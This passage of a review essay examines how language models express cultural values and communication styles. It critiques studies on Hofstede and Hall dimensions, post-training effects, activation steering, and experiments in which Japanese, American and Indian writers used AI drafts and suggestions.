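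The paper predicted that Asian and Latin American countries would be high-context in Hall's sense and Western countries low-context. It reports that no model followed this pattern, and that models placed the United States highest on context. It also reports that the human results did not follow the pattern, but its own ranking of those results suggests that they did, at least at the two ends. In that ranking, Indonesia, Mexico and Argentina were the most high-context countries, and Italy, Germany and France the most low-context.

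Neither result is much of a test of Hall's theory, because word counts can't measure what a writer leaves unsaid. Some of the human samples were also tiny, with 52 questions from Thailand and 54 from Mexico, so the order of the countries could easily change with more data. The small samples may also partly explain why people's questions varied more between countries than the models' did.

Eriksson and colleagues had far more data and also found that models make countries too similar, with estimated differences between societies less than half as large as in the survey. The models exaggerated the differences between situations within a society, so a preference for middling numbers doesn't fully explain this. They were also poor at judging which societies would find a behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. They did much better on kissing and flirting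 than on talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, models are most accurate about the cultural differences that people comment on.

When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were very close to those they gave for the United States. But they weren't especially close to the answers of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies, depending on the model.

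### Checking for agreement before giving a score

All these comparisons give each country one score, which assumes that its people have something in common that the score describes. Suppose half of a country's respondents rate job security as 1 and the other half as 5. The national average is 3, although nobody gave that answer, and it would also be 3 if everyone had.

Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory in the 1980s to find out whether a group shares a set of answers. The method correlates the answers of each pair of respondents across many questions and tests for a single pattern behind the correlations. If 100 people all correlate with one another at 0.5, one pattern accounts for 50.5% of the variation. If they don't correlate at all, any one pattern accounts for 1%. When the pattern is strong enough, the method estimates the group's shared answers, giving more weight to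 people whose answers fit the pattern closely.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied this to World Values Survey data from ten countries. For each country, they also asked ten models to answer as someone from there, using six different wordings, which gave 60 sets of model answers. They then compared the people's shared answers with the models', and how strongly the members of each group agreed with one another. The table gives results for three of their 12 topics, averaged over five ethnically homogeneous countries, such as Japan and Germany, and five diverse ones, such as Malaysia and the United States.

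| Topic and countries | Shared answers that matched | Models' agreement minus people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption, homogeneous | 88% | +0.12 |
| Corruption, diverse | 80% | +0.23 |
| Science and technology, homogeneous | 48% | +0.15 |
| Science and technology, diverse | 36% | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being, homogeneous | 36% | −0.31 |
| Happiness and well-being, diverse | 44% | −0.03 |

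The models agreed with one another more than people do on both corruption and science and technology. Their answers on corruption were mostly right, but more than half of their shared answers on science and technology were wrong. An average of the models' answers would look equally trustworthy on both topics.

The result for happiness needs careful interpretation because the questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or cash. In Germany or Japan, most people presumably answer "never", and the method counts this as strong agreement even though it reflects wealth rather than a shared belief.

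The method can also make a divided country look united. If the 100 people form two equal camps, with correlations of 0.5 within each camp and −0.5 between them, one pattern still accounts for 50.5% of the variation. Researchers can normally see the division because one camp has negative scores, but Pothugunta and Lalor's formula uses the absolute value of each score, which removes the sign.

Hofstede's dimensions were left out because the method needs individual answers. Researchers could still use the method on a model before comparing languages. For example, they would ask the same questions in Japanese many times, with different wordings and orders of options, and check whether the answers follow one pattern. If they don't, the model has no stable Japanese profile to compare with Japan's score.

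## Studies of training and of model internals: where the differences come from

Even if a model had a stable Japanese profile that matched Japan's score, the match could have several causes. Researchers can narrow them down by comparing the model before and after a stage of training, or by changing part of its internals and checking which answers change.

### Four routes into a model

Cultural differences enter a model's outputs most directly through habits of speech in the text of each language, such as hedging in Japanese. A model should reproduce these habits no matter who is asking.

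Developers can also weaken such habits by training the assistant mostly on English examples or translations of them. The model then answers in Danish much as it would in English. This kind of training better explains why answers are similar across languages than why they differ.

Post-training adds the preferences of whoever judged the answers. These preferences should appear in every language the training carried over to, and models from different companies should respond differently to the same prompt.

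Finally, a model that relies on descriptions of national character, including textbook summaries of Hofstede and Hall, will change its answers when the prompt indicates where the user is from, whatever language the prompt is in.

| Route | Only the language changes, with the country stated | Only the stated country changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech habits in each language's text | Style changes | Style hardly changes |
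| Translated or English-centred training | Little change | No prediction of its own |
| Preferences rewarded in post-training | Little change, but companies differ | Little change if the preference is strong |
| Descriptions of national character | Little change | Answers move towards the description |

A prompt in Japanese that names no country could trigger a model's description of the Japanese as indirect as well as its habit of indirect speech. These two influences overlap, since Japanese authors have also written many books about how indirect the Japanese are.

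The existing results suggest that different behaviours have different sources. GPT-4o's hedging in Japanese looks like a speech habit. Advice seems to depend more on descriptions, because adding "I am from Japan" to an English prompt changed it more than switching the prompt to Japanese did. If the opposite language effects that Jeripity Venkata found in Claude and Gemini are real, they must come from how the two companies built their models.

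### When the model has learned the theory

If a model is indirect with Japanese users because its training text included summaries of Hall's work, its answers will fit his theory even if Japanese people are actually blunt. The fit then shows only that the model has learned the theory.

Researchers could use an invented country to test how much a description alone changes a model's answers. They could tell the model that the user comes from Velmora, where people are collectivist and high-context, and see whether it starts to hint. No Velmoran text exists, so any change would have to come from the description. A more expensive test would train two small models on the same text, except that every account of Hofstede, Hall and national character would be removed for one of them. If only the model trained on those accounts became indirect with Japanese users, the accounts would have caused the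 behavior that the theory predicts.

Developers can also deliberately build Hofstede's theory into their models. *CulFiT* tells a model to be a chatbot that knows a culture very well, then measures its cultural understanding by its distance from Hofstede's scores, for nine cultures. If developers chose training methods by this measure, their models would fit Hofstede's scores better, but that fit could not then be used as evidence for his theory.

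### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested what happens when training rewards only one side of a cultural disagreement. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on Hofstede's six dimensions. Each dilemma has two answers, one for each end of a dimension. On individualism, for example, one of the individualist answers is to assess students on their own performance. (GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas and research students reviewed them, so they partly reflect GPT-4's idea of Hofstede.)

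The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 towards each end of each dimension, making twelve versions of each model. They tested these on dilemmas left out of the training, including all those about work and family. The table shows the averages for Llama. The last column gives the averages for the same models after further training on telling the two sides apart.

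| Share of dilemmas on which the model... | Before | After one-sided training | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chose the trained side when told nothing | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| followed instructions to take each side in turn | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| identified which answer matched each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The 50% is automatic, because every version trained towards one end has a counterpart trained towards the other.)

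One-sided training therefore changed the models' default answer and nearly eliminated their ability to choose the other side's answer on request. The default also carried over to work and family, where the models chose the trained side 99% of the time. A developer could give a model a consistent "individualist" or "collectivist" profile this way without teaching it anything about a culture.

Dierking and colleagues link the loss to recognition because the models mostly failed to identify which answer the other side would give, and only occasionally identified it but still chose the wrong one. But the 11% score doesn't show that the models had lost this knowledge. Guessing would get both sides right on about 25% of dilemmas, and always picking the trained answer would score zero. The low score may reflect a tendency to pick the trained answer whatever the question, and the quick recovery fits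 this reading. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33% during one-sided training while instruction-following fell from 46% to 31%, so the two don't always decline together.

The loss was also much smaller when the models wrote freely. An LLM judge rated how well they followed an instruction to argue for the untrained side, and the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, where 7 is the best score and 4 is neutral. Someone who asked one of these models for collectivist advice would probably still get some, despite the multiple-choice results.

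### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. A "reward model" learns from people's choices to score answers, and the developer then trains the main model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. For a choice between two answers, the ideal result of this training is

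new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where the reward gap is the difference between the two scores, and a larger β ties the model less tightly to its starting point.

The researchers flipped the preferred answer on some of the training dilemmas to imitate disagreement among judges. The table applies the formula to the researchers' typical reward gaps for individualism, starting from even odds.

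| Dilemmas on which the individualist answer was preferred | Reward gap | Individualist answers, β = 5 | Individualist answers, β = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.14 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 0.01 | 51% | 62% |

Training can thus turn a three-to-one majority into near-unanimity. The actual runs followed this pattern less neatly. With the strongest setting (β = 1000), the models chose the trained side on 93% of dilemmas after training on a 75% majority and on 70% after a 55% majority, averaged over all dimensions. If most of a company's judges slightly prefer frank answers, its model could become frank almost all the time, and we could explain this without a theory of national culture.

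Dierking and colleagues point out that their training is deliberately one-sided and doesn't represent how deployed models are trained, since developers of those models combine many goals. Released models still respond to some cultural instructions. Country labels brought seven of the eight models that Luther and Brown tested closer to the intended countries.

### Released models before and after post-training

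*Whose Norms?* (2026) made a more realistic comparison, between released open models and their versions from before post-training. It looked at how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. Post-training moved Llama clearly, and Qwen slightly, towards allowing the preference. It moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm. The maker's country doesn't predict the direction, because Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese and moved in opposite directions. Llama is American and Mistral is French.

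*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of Arabic, comes closest to separating the effects of the text a model learned from and the effects of its post-training. It trained three models that had not yet become assistants on an Arabic translation of UltraChat, a set of example conversations with no specifically Arabic content. It then scored these models and the developers' own assistant versions from 1 to 5 on how culturally appropriate their behaviour was.

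| Model | Developer's own post-training | Translated UltraChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fanar-1 (specialized in Arabic) | 3.35 | 2.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.68 | 2.52 |

Fanar-1 is Gemma 2 9B with further training on Arabic text, so these two models are the most useful pair to compare. Fanar leads by 0.44 points when each model has its own developer's post-training, but by only 0.06 when both are post-trained on the same translated conversations. The study concludes that cultural appropriateness comes mainly from post-training and that further training on Arabic text adds little by itself.

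Fanar may instead have learned Arabic habits from the text and lost them when it was trained on the translated conversations. Post-training would still be decisive, but English-centred examples could then remove a cultural pattern as well as fail to add one. The developers' training may also have been generally better, which could explain part of the drop in all three models. The appropriateness score fell most on topics such as vice and prohibited things, and it doesn't show whether a model became more direct.

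*The Alignment Veto* (2025) argues that safety training suppresses cultural knowledge, and researchers could reuse its design to study directness. It covers 26 models, some of them at up to four stages of training, and 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each question appears in English and the local language, in three versions: with no nationality, with an instruction to imagine being from the country, and with a request to predict how an average person there would respond. If indirectness comes from Arabic speech habits, it should appear in responses to Arabic prompts that mention no nationality, even at the earliest stage of training.

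### Does better Danish mean more Danish values?

*Multilingual != Multicultural* derived opposite predictions from two of the routes. A model prompted in Danish should give Danish opinions if the values it expresses in Danish come from Danish text, and American opinions if they come from English-centred post-training.

In the study, researchers asked models to imagine surveying people about a topic and to write down the replies. They used GPT-3.5 to label each reply as for or against, then correlated the share in favour with real survey results across many topics. They tested Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three generations of OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

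In all four languages, the Gemma models with a better command of the language also agreed more with its speakers' values. Among the OpenAI models, the relationship was negative or not significant outside English. A model that is better at Danish therefore doesn't reliably agree more with Danish speakers' values. However, the comparison covered only a few models from each family, and bigger models differ in more than their language skills.

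A model's consistency (how similar its answers were when researchers repeated a topic) predicted its agreement with people better than its language ability did. This is probably partly because inconsistent answers limit how strongly a model's answers can correlate with people's. If a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.4 and those of repeated human samples at 0.75, even a model whose average opinions matched people's could reach a correlation of only about √(0.4 × 0.75) = 0.55 with them. Increasing its consistency to 0.7 would raise this limit to 0.72 without changing its values. The study therefore controls for consistency.

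The countries' opinions are also similar, with most correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would match Danish opinion fairly well.

### Looking for individualism inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers or change them while the model is answering. If a change makes the answers more individualist, it has at least affected something the model uses to produce such answers.

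Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked specifically for individualism in model activations. For each of 16 statements from a psychological scale of individualism and collectivism, they had a Qwen model write 20 scenarios, each with one individualist and one collectivist reaction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate "features", to find features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other.

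Strengthening one such feature led to output that described independence and self-reliance as "of paramount importance", while weakening it led to output that favoured connection and interdependence. With the feature unchanged, the output described both independence and interdependence as crucial but leaned towards interdependence.

This is the closest thing in these studies to a way to adjust a model's individualism, but the only evidence is a few example answers from a pilot. The feature may represent independence more generally, since the answer given when it was strengthened also discussed the self-determination of nations. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the feature is more active in English than in Japanese, or whether it affects how bluntly the model corrects someone.

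Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, made more systematic measurements, but used the two axes on which World Values Survey researchers map countries, not Hofstede's dimensions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, authority and national pride, and the other runs from "survival" to "self-expression" and covers security, trust and political protest. Dang et al. turned the survey questions into 600 dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and recorded the probability that three small models assigned to each option.

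Each direction is the average difference between a model's activations for the two options, calculated over half of the dilemmas. Adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations shifted its choices on the other half of the dilemmas one way, and subtracting it shifted them the other way. The text used to find the directions mentioned no countries. Combining the directions with a description of a country's typical survey answers usually brought the models closer to that country's position than either method alone.

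When the researchers pushed a model along one axis, it also moved 72% to 81% as far along the other. Dang and colleagues note that the axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.474, and suggest that the models mirror this. If both axes were in standard deviations, that correlation would correspond to a shift of about 47%, so the models may link the axes more tightly than people do, although the scales aren't strictly comparable. Attitudes to abortion belong to one axis and attitudes to homosexuality to the other, and a model could easily treat both as a single contrast between progressive and conservative.

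A single direction may also be too simple to represent a whole country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gave the model Phi-4 one fixed direction per country, as a comparison for its own method. The directions matched the target poorly. The paper suggests this was because the target had six attributes, but notes that a better search might find a stronger direction.

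### Neurons for languages and cultures

Other researchers look at individual neurons, the single numbers within a layer. They identify language-specific neurons by recording how often each neuron is active in each language and keeping those active mainly in one or a few. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) extends this kind of search to culture and tries to separate culture neurons from language neurons. If the separation is reliable, it could help distinguish patterns a model learned from how Japanese text is written from those it learned from descriptions of Japan.

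*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also selects the neurons that are most active when a model answers questions. But an active neuron may have no effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that was active in 88% of the texts showing conscientiousness and 10% of those showing its opposite, yet changing it barely altered the output. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore selects neurons by how strongly they influence the answer.

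These neuron studies mainly examine cultural knowledge and understanding. A neuron that helps a model answer questions about Japanese festivals may not affect how it phrases a refusal. None of the studies of model internals reports a feature for Hall's idea of context. To look for one, researchers could write pairs of messages that make the same point, one spelling it out and the other relying on shared background, and find the direction in the model's activations that leads from the explicit messages to the implicit ones. If Hall's distinction explains the models' behaviour, Japanese prompts should move the activations in that direction, and adding that direction while the model answers in English should make it leave more unsaid.

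### Building Hall into the design

CALM starts from the theory instead of looking for it. *CALM* adds components to an existing model, Qwen3-32B, that process a text in several steps:

1. They separate what the text is about from its explicit cultural signs, such as honorifics and idioms, and from subtler ones, such as tone and indirectness.
2. Training pulls together the representations of texts with the same cultural label and pushes apart those with different labels.
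3. The combined signs go to 12 small "expert" networks, four for each of three dimensions: contextuality, interpersonality and normativity.
4. The system writes itself an instruction based on the result, produces an answer, and revises it once if the answer doesn't seem to fit the culture.

Contextuality is the component based on Hall. Interpersonality, which covers directness, hedging and softened requests, comes from Brown and Levinson's politeness theory rather than from Hofstede. Normativity covers what a culture considers appropriate or offensive, and combines Hofstede's values with those of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

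CALM classified English posts as hateful or not, by the standards of five countries, with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4. On judging whether statements about cultures are true, it scored 89.1 on a measure combining precision and recall, higher than the open models it was compared with but lower than GPT-4's 93.1. These tasks measure how well CALM judges other people's text, not how directly CALM itself writes.

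The best evidence for the dimensions is that the score for cultural statements fell from 89.1 to 82.9 when the researchers removed them by putting all the experts into one undivided group. But the score fell about as much when they replaced the experts with a single ordinary network (83.5) or changed only how inputs reach the experts (83.1), so the drop doesn't show that Hall's or Hofstede's categories were the right ones.

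The experts may also be less specialized than their names suggest. All three groups receive the same input and use the same equations. Training is supposed to make them specialize, but the paper doesn't report checking whether the contextuality experts respond more to messages that leave things unsaid. A useful test would compare CALM with a version whose three groups aren't based on any theory.

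Even if Hall's categories did improve the scores, that alone would not show that they explain the differences in outputs. A category can help a program sort texts because it correlates with something else, such as formality or region, and CALM's training labels come partly from language and region. The paper also warns that fixed dimensions can oversimplify cultures. A direct test would have CALM write corrections in Japanese and English with the contextuality experts on and off, and check whether readers who lack the background find the versions written with the experts on harder to understand.

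## Experiments with people who write and read with AI

To answer questions that studies of training can't, researchers have given people something to write or read with an AI's help. These experiments test whether Japanese and American professionals write in the styles that the theories predict, whether AI text changes those styles, and whether users want a model to write like people in their country.

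### Three emails to a boss

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, published in September 2026, Shintaro Sakai and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees each write three emails to an imaginary boss they had supposedly known for several years. One email asked for three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding, one objected to a change in how a project collected its data, and one turned down a new assignment.

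Participants wrote three emails in their native language, the first without AI. For each of the other two, a button brought up a ready-made draft that they could edit or ignore. One draft was low-context and the other was high-context. The researchers rotated the topics and the order of the two drafts.

They then counted 20 kinds of marker in each email. Eight were signs of indirectness, such as hedges, hints and passive constructions. The other twelve were signs of imposition mitigation, such as apologies, thanks, polite request forms and stock greetings. The score is the number of markers per 100 words, so a 50-word email with one apology and one "I hope this email finds you well" scores 4. Adding 50 words without markers would halve the score to 2.

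Without a draft, the Japanese employees scored significantly higher than the Americans, as the researchers had predicted. The difference came mainly from apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely", which all count as imposition mitigation. The two groups therefore differed mostly in politeness. Like other marker counts, the score doesn't show whether the Japanese emails left more unsaid.

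The scores also depend on translation, because the researchers translated the Japanese emails into English before one bilingual coder counted the markers. Two of the high-context drafts open with "Thank you for your hard work", a routine greeting in Japanese offices that looks like a special effort to be gracious in English. The coder checked the Japanese originals, but using a list of markers designed for English may still raise the scores of Japanese emails for ordinary set phrases.

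### How far the drafts moved people

The table shows how much the average score changed from the first email, in markers per 100 words.

| Writers | With the low-context draft | With the high-context draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' scores shifted a lot with the draft that didn't match their country's supposed style and very little with the one that did. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive. That fits the result, but it doesn't mean that a mismatch makes people easier to influence. Suppose a draft scores 10, a Japanese employee's own emails score 10, and an American's score 5. If both send the draft unchanged, the American's score shifts 5 points and the Japanese employee's doesn't shift, although the draft has completely replaced what each would have written.

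A better measure of influence is how much of the final email came from the draft. Japanese employees took 90% of their words from the matched draft and 87% from the mismatched one, while Americans took 95% and 94%. Neither group relied more on the mismatched draft, and the Japanese relied on it slightly less. Mismatched drafts produced bigger shifts because they were further from what people would have written on their own.

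The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the original gap between the two groups. If both groups ended up with about the same score when they used the same draft, the Japanese group must have started about 3.2 points higher (3.70 − 0.53) or 4.7 points higher (4.90 − 0.23), depending on the draft.

The researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 54 drafts, then chose the topics with the greatest contrast and used the highest- and lowest-scoring draft for each. This was a sensible way to test whether drafts can change people's style at all, but ordinary AI drafts would probably have smaller effects. The high-context request for leave contains five apologies. It also states the dates, the reason, the boss's policy and the plan for covering the work, which leaves the boss little to infer.

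The American results also describe only people who were willing to use AI. The analysis included only participants who opened both drafts, and 97% of the Japanese did so, compared with 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who opened neither draft said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. Sakai and colleagues also point to a survey in which 50% of Americans and 28% of Japanese people were more concerned than excited about AI. Different attitudes to AI could therefore change how people's emails sound, whatever their own style.

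### Is Japanese a high-context language?

All three models used more markers when the prompt was in Japanese. Each figure below is the average of nine drafts, in markers per 100 words.

| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

All three high-context drafts in the experiment came from Japanese prompts, and all three low-context ones came from English prompts. Sakai and colleagues call the pattern "consistent with Japanese being a high-context language". It is, but this mostly restates the finding. Much of the evidence that Japanese is high-context is that people apologise more and soften their requests when they write it, and the score counts these same habits.

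Hall's idea would explain something if it predicted a result that isn't already part of the score. Researchers could test this by asking for the same drafts but making the imaginary boss someone the employee has never met. Hall's account predicts that the Japanese drafts would then be more explicit, while politeness theory predicts more softening. If the models added apologies and hedges for the new boss, their Japanese style would look like politeness rather than high-context communication.

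The theory also does not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.5 used fewer markers in Japanese than Claude did in English, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language.

### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested shorter suggestions. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. The topics came from Hofstede's "cultural onion", in which symbols, heroes and rituals surround a core of values. People wrote about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

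The Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%. AI text made up 53% of what the Indians wrote, compared with 42% for the Americans. The two groups' texts were also more alike when both groups used suggestions. Average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The researchers compared the essays of Indians who had suggestions with those of Americans who didn't, and the reverse. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the significance tests overstate their certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when all the essays came from 118 people.

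The leave request is closest to the email experiment. The researchers trained a simple program to guess from the text whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right for 83% of the emails written without suggestions but only 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have done almost as well, since 55% of the people who had suggestions were Indian, so the suggestions had removed nearly everything the program could use to tell the groups apart.

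We don't know what they removed. Better grammar is unlikely to be the main reason, because errors across all the texts fell by similar amounts in both groups. GPT-4o often suggested stock wording such as "finds you well" to everyone, which would make any two emails more alike. The researchers didn't count hedges or apologies, so the result doesn't show that the Indian participants became more direct.

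The suggestions also did not make the texts more individualist in any obvious way. They were Western, since the first suggested food was always pizza or sushi and the first festival was always Christmas. But "family and friends" was also one of the most common suggestions for the festival task. People who wrote about Diwali with AI wrote less about worship and more about sweets, presents and family gatherings. Someone who equated "Western" with "individualist" would have expected them to write less about family.

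The participants' own values don't fit that equation either. The Indians and Americans differed on eight of the ten values in a questionnaire, but not on self-direction, which is probably the closest of the ten to individualism.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, found an even larger difference in how much people relied on suggestions. AI text made up 44% of what 73 Indians wrote and 18% of what 76 Americans wrote. One possible reason is that suggestions in English are more useful to people who grew up speaking another language. The Japanese employees, who wrote in their own language, kept slightly less of the AI's text than the Americans did.

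### Relying on a confident answer

Style also affects readers. Rathi and colleagues tested whether bilingual people rely on an AI's answers to geography questions, then combined the results with GPT-4o's error rate on exam questions.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers relied on a strongly worded answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
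| Both at once | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the two rates, using unrounded figures, to estimate how often a reader would accept a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The estimate is highest for Japanese, although GPT-4o mostly hedged in that language. It doesn't take into account how often the model sounds so sure, so it isn't the risk for an average answer. It also assumes that people treat exam questions the way they treat geography trivia. (The English reliance figure averages all three bilingual groups.)

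These readers took Japanese hedges less seriously than English ones, although Hall's theory suggests that people in a high-context culture should be alert to hints. If a developer made a model hedge as often as Japanese speakers do, its output would match the local style, but readers might not realise which answers were really uncertain.

### Translating an American email for a Japanese boss

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Helene Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate each of five emails from American employees to their supervisors into Japanese, using three prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a translation. The "audience" prompt said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor, told the model to act as an experienced translator and asked for a polite tone. The longest prompt also explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers of Japanese then rated all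 15 translations from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | How appropriate the email was | Willingness to do what it asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Audience and etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Readers preferred the adapted versions, but the plain translations already did well and the gains were modest. About two-thirds of the improvement in appropriateness came with the audience prompt. Adding the etiquette, with its summary of Hall and Hofstede, raised the rating by another 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4.5 apparently needed to know who would read the email much more than it needed the theory. (The audience prompt changed several things at once, so we can't credit the mention of Japan alone.)

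The adapted translations used family names and more intensifiers, with 12 in each adapted set compared with 7 in the plain one. The emails' directness hardly changed, even when the prompt said that Japanese communication is often indirect. This agrees with the email experiment, where the difference between countries was also mainly in politeness.

We can't tell whether readers would have liked a less direct version. They rated politeness, directness and formality separately, but the ratings were so closely related that they seem to reflect one overall impression.

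### Should a model adapt to the user's country?

Unless its developer intervenes, a model's writing style will probably suit some countries better than others. Sakai and colleagues therefore want writing assistants to adapt to each user. They suggest an assistant could learn a user's style from language settings, a few questions at the start or the user's past edits.

Their best argument is that the sender suffers the consequences of a mistake. A Japanese employee whose email seems too blunt may offend a superior, while an American who apologises too much probably risks less. They also worry that people will learn from the AI-written emails they receive, and that a local style could gradually disappear as a result. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only one session, so it can't show whether anyone's habits changed.

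The main objection is that a country's average describes many of its people badly, since most of the variation in values is within countries. A developer who gives every Japanese user an apologetic draft ignores the differences among them. The model may also have learned this style from stereotypes.

Adapting drafts to a country's average can make people within that country write more alike. Suppose one Japanese employee's emails normally score 6 and another's score 14, and both accept a draft that scores 10. The Japanese average hasn't changed, but the difference between the two employees' emails has disappeared.

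Something like this may have happened in the email experiment. For each extra marker in a person's unaided email, the change in their later emails was 0.93 points lower, after adjusting for other factors, so only about 7% of the original difference between two people remained once they used a draft. Part of this narrowing would have happened without AI, because one email is a rough measure of someone's style and the topics differed. A second unaided email would have shown how much. The Japanese average barely changed (+0.23), but that doesn't show that individual Japanese employees kept their own styles.

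It is also unclear whether AI should adapt text to the writer's country or the reader's. Tenzer and colleagues adapted emails to the reader, while Sakai and colleagues propose adapting drafts to the writer. These approaches conflict when a Japanese employee writes to an American boss.

Some users may not want an assistant to classify them. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a paper on Black users of AI writing tools, one woman called it "really scary" to think what a system might conclude from her membership of groups for people of colour. Nationality may feel less sensitive, but the assistant would still be using a group someone belongs to to guess how they write.

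### What individuals prefer

Sakai and colleagues asked people which of their two drafts had felt more natural or appropriate. Of the Japanese employees, 49% chose the high-context draft, 19% chose the low-context one and 23% found both equally natural. Of the Americans, 30% chose the low-context draft, 22% chose the high-context one and 40% found both equally natural. The Americans' preference for the low-context draft is small enough to be due to chance.

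These answers allow a rough comparison of policies. For each policy, the table shows how many people would get a draft they found at least as natural as the other one, excluding those who liked neither.

| Policy | Japanese | Americans | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-context draft for all | 42% | 71% | 57% |
| High-context draft for all | 72% | 63% | 67% |
| Draft matched to country | 72% | 71% | 71% |
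| Each person chooses | 91% | 93% | 92% |

Matching drafts to countries does only 4 percentage points better than giving everyone the more apologetic draft. Letting people choose does 21 points better than matching. The real advantage of choice is probably smaller, because each person's two drafts were about different topics, and some people may have preferred a draft for its content. Choosing also takes effort. Still, country seems to be a weak guide to which draft a particular person will like, especially in the United States.

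People don't often ask for cultural adaptation when they describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed short answers from 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and 22% asked for politeness. Only 12% wanted some kind of customisation, and 1% explicitly rejected personalisation.

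Even that 12% covers much more than culture. Many of these people wanted the AI to behave differently at work than when telling stories, a distinction the question had suggested. Others wanted it to follow their religion or use "Gen Z lingo". Only two of the 1,500 asked for anything that the researchers classed as collaboration or collectivism. People answered briefly with whatever came to mind, so someone who didn't mention local manners might still be annoyed by a rude email.

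Preferences may also be hard to learn from the usual training data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from Meta, found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of 21 models. If someone who likes blunt corrections has to choose between two equally gentle ones, the developer learns nothing about bluntness from the choice. Models would have to offer more varied answers before developers could find out who prefers which, and whether those preferences differ much by country.

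Tenzer and colleagues suggest letting users choose a profile, such as "Japanese workplace" or "U.S. workplace". A blunt writer in Osaka could then choose the U.S. profile, and a Canadian could choose the Japanese one for a letter to Tokyo. But the labels would still tie directness to nationality. Settings labeled "more direct" or "more apologetic" would give users the same control without requiring any theory about countries.

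Another approach is to tell people about the AI and let them decide how much of its text to use. Gao and colleagues showed some writers a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family and work are. AI text made up 24% of their writing, compared with 36% for writers who hadn't seen the chart. The share was lower with the chart for both Indians (36% against 51%) and Americans (11% against 22%).

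The chart may not explain the whole reduction. This group took a survey about their own values after writing, while people who hadn't seen the chart took it before. When another group took the survey first and then saw the chart, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. Most of the AI's suggestions also had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart may have made people warier of AI text in general without helping them notice a style that wasn't theirs.
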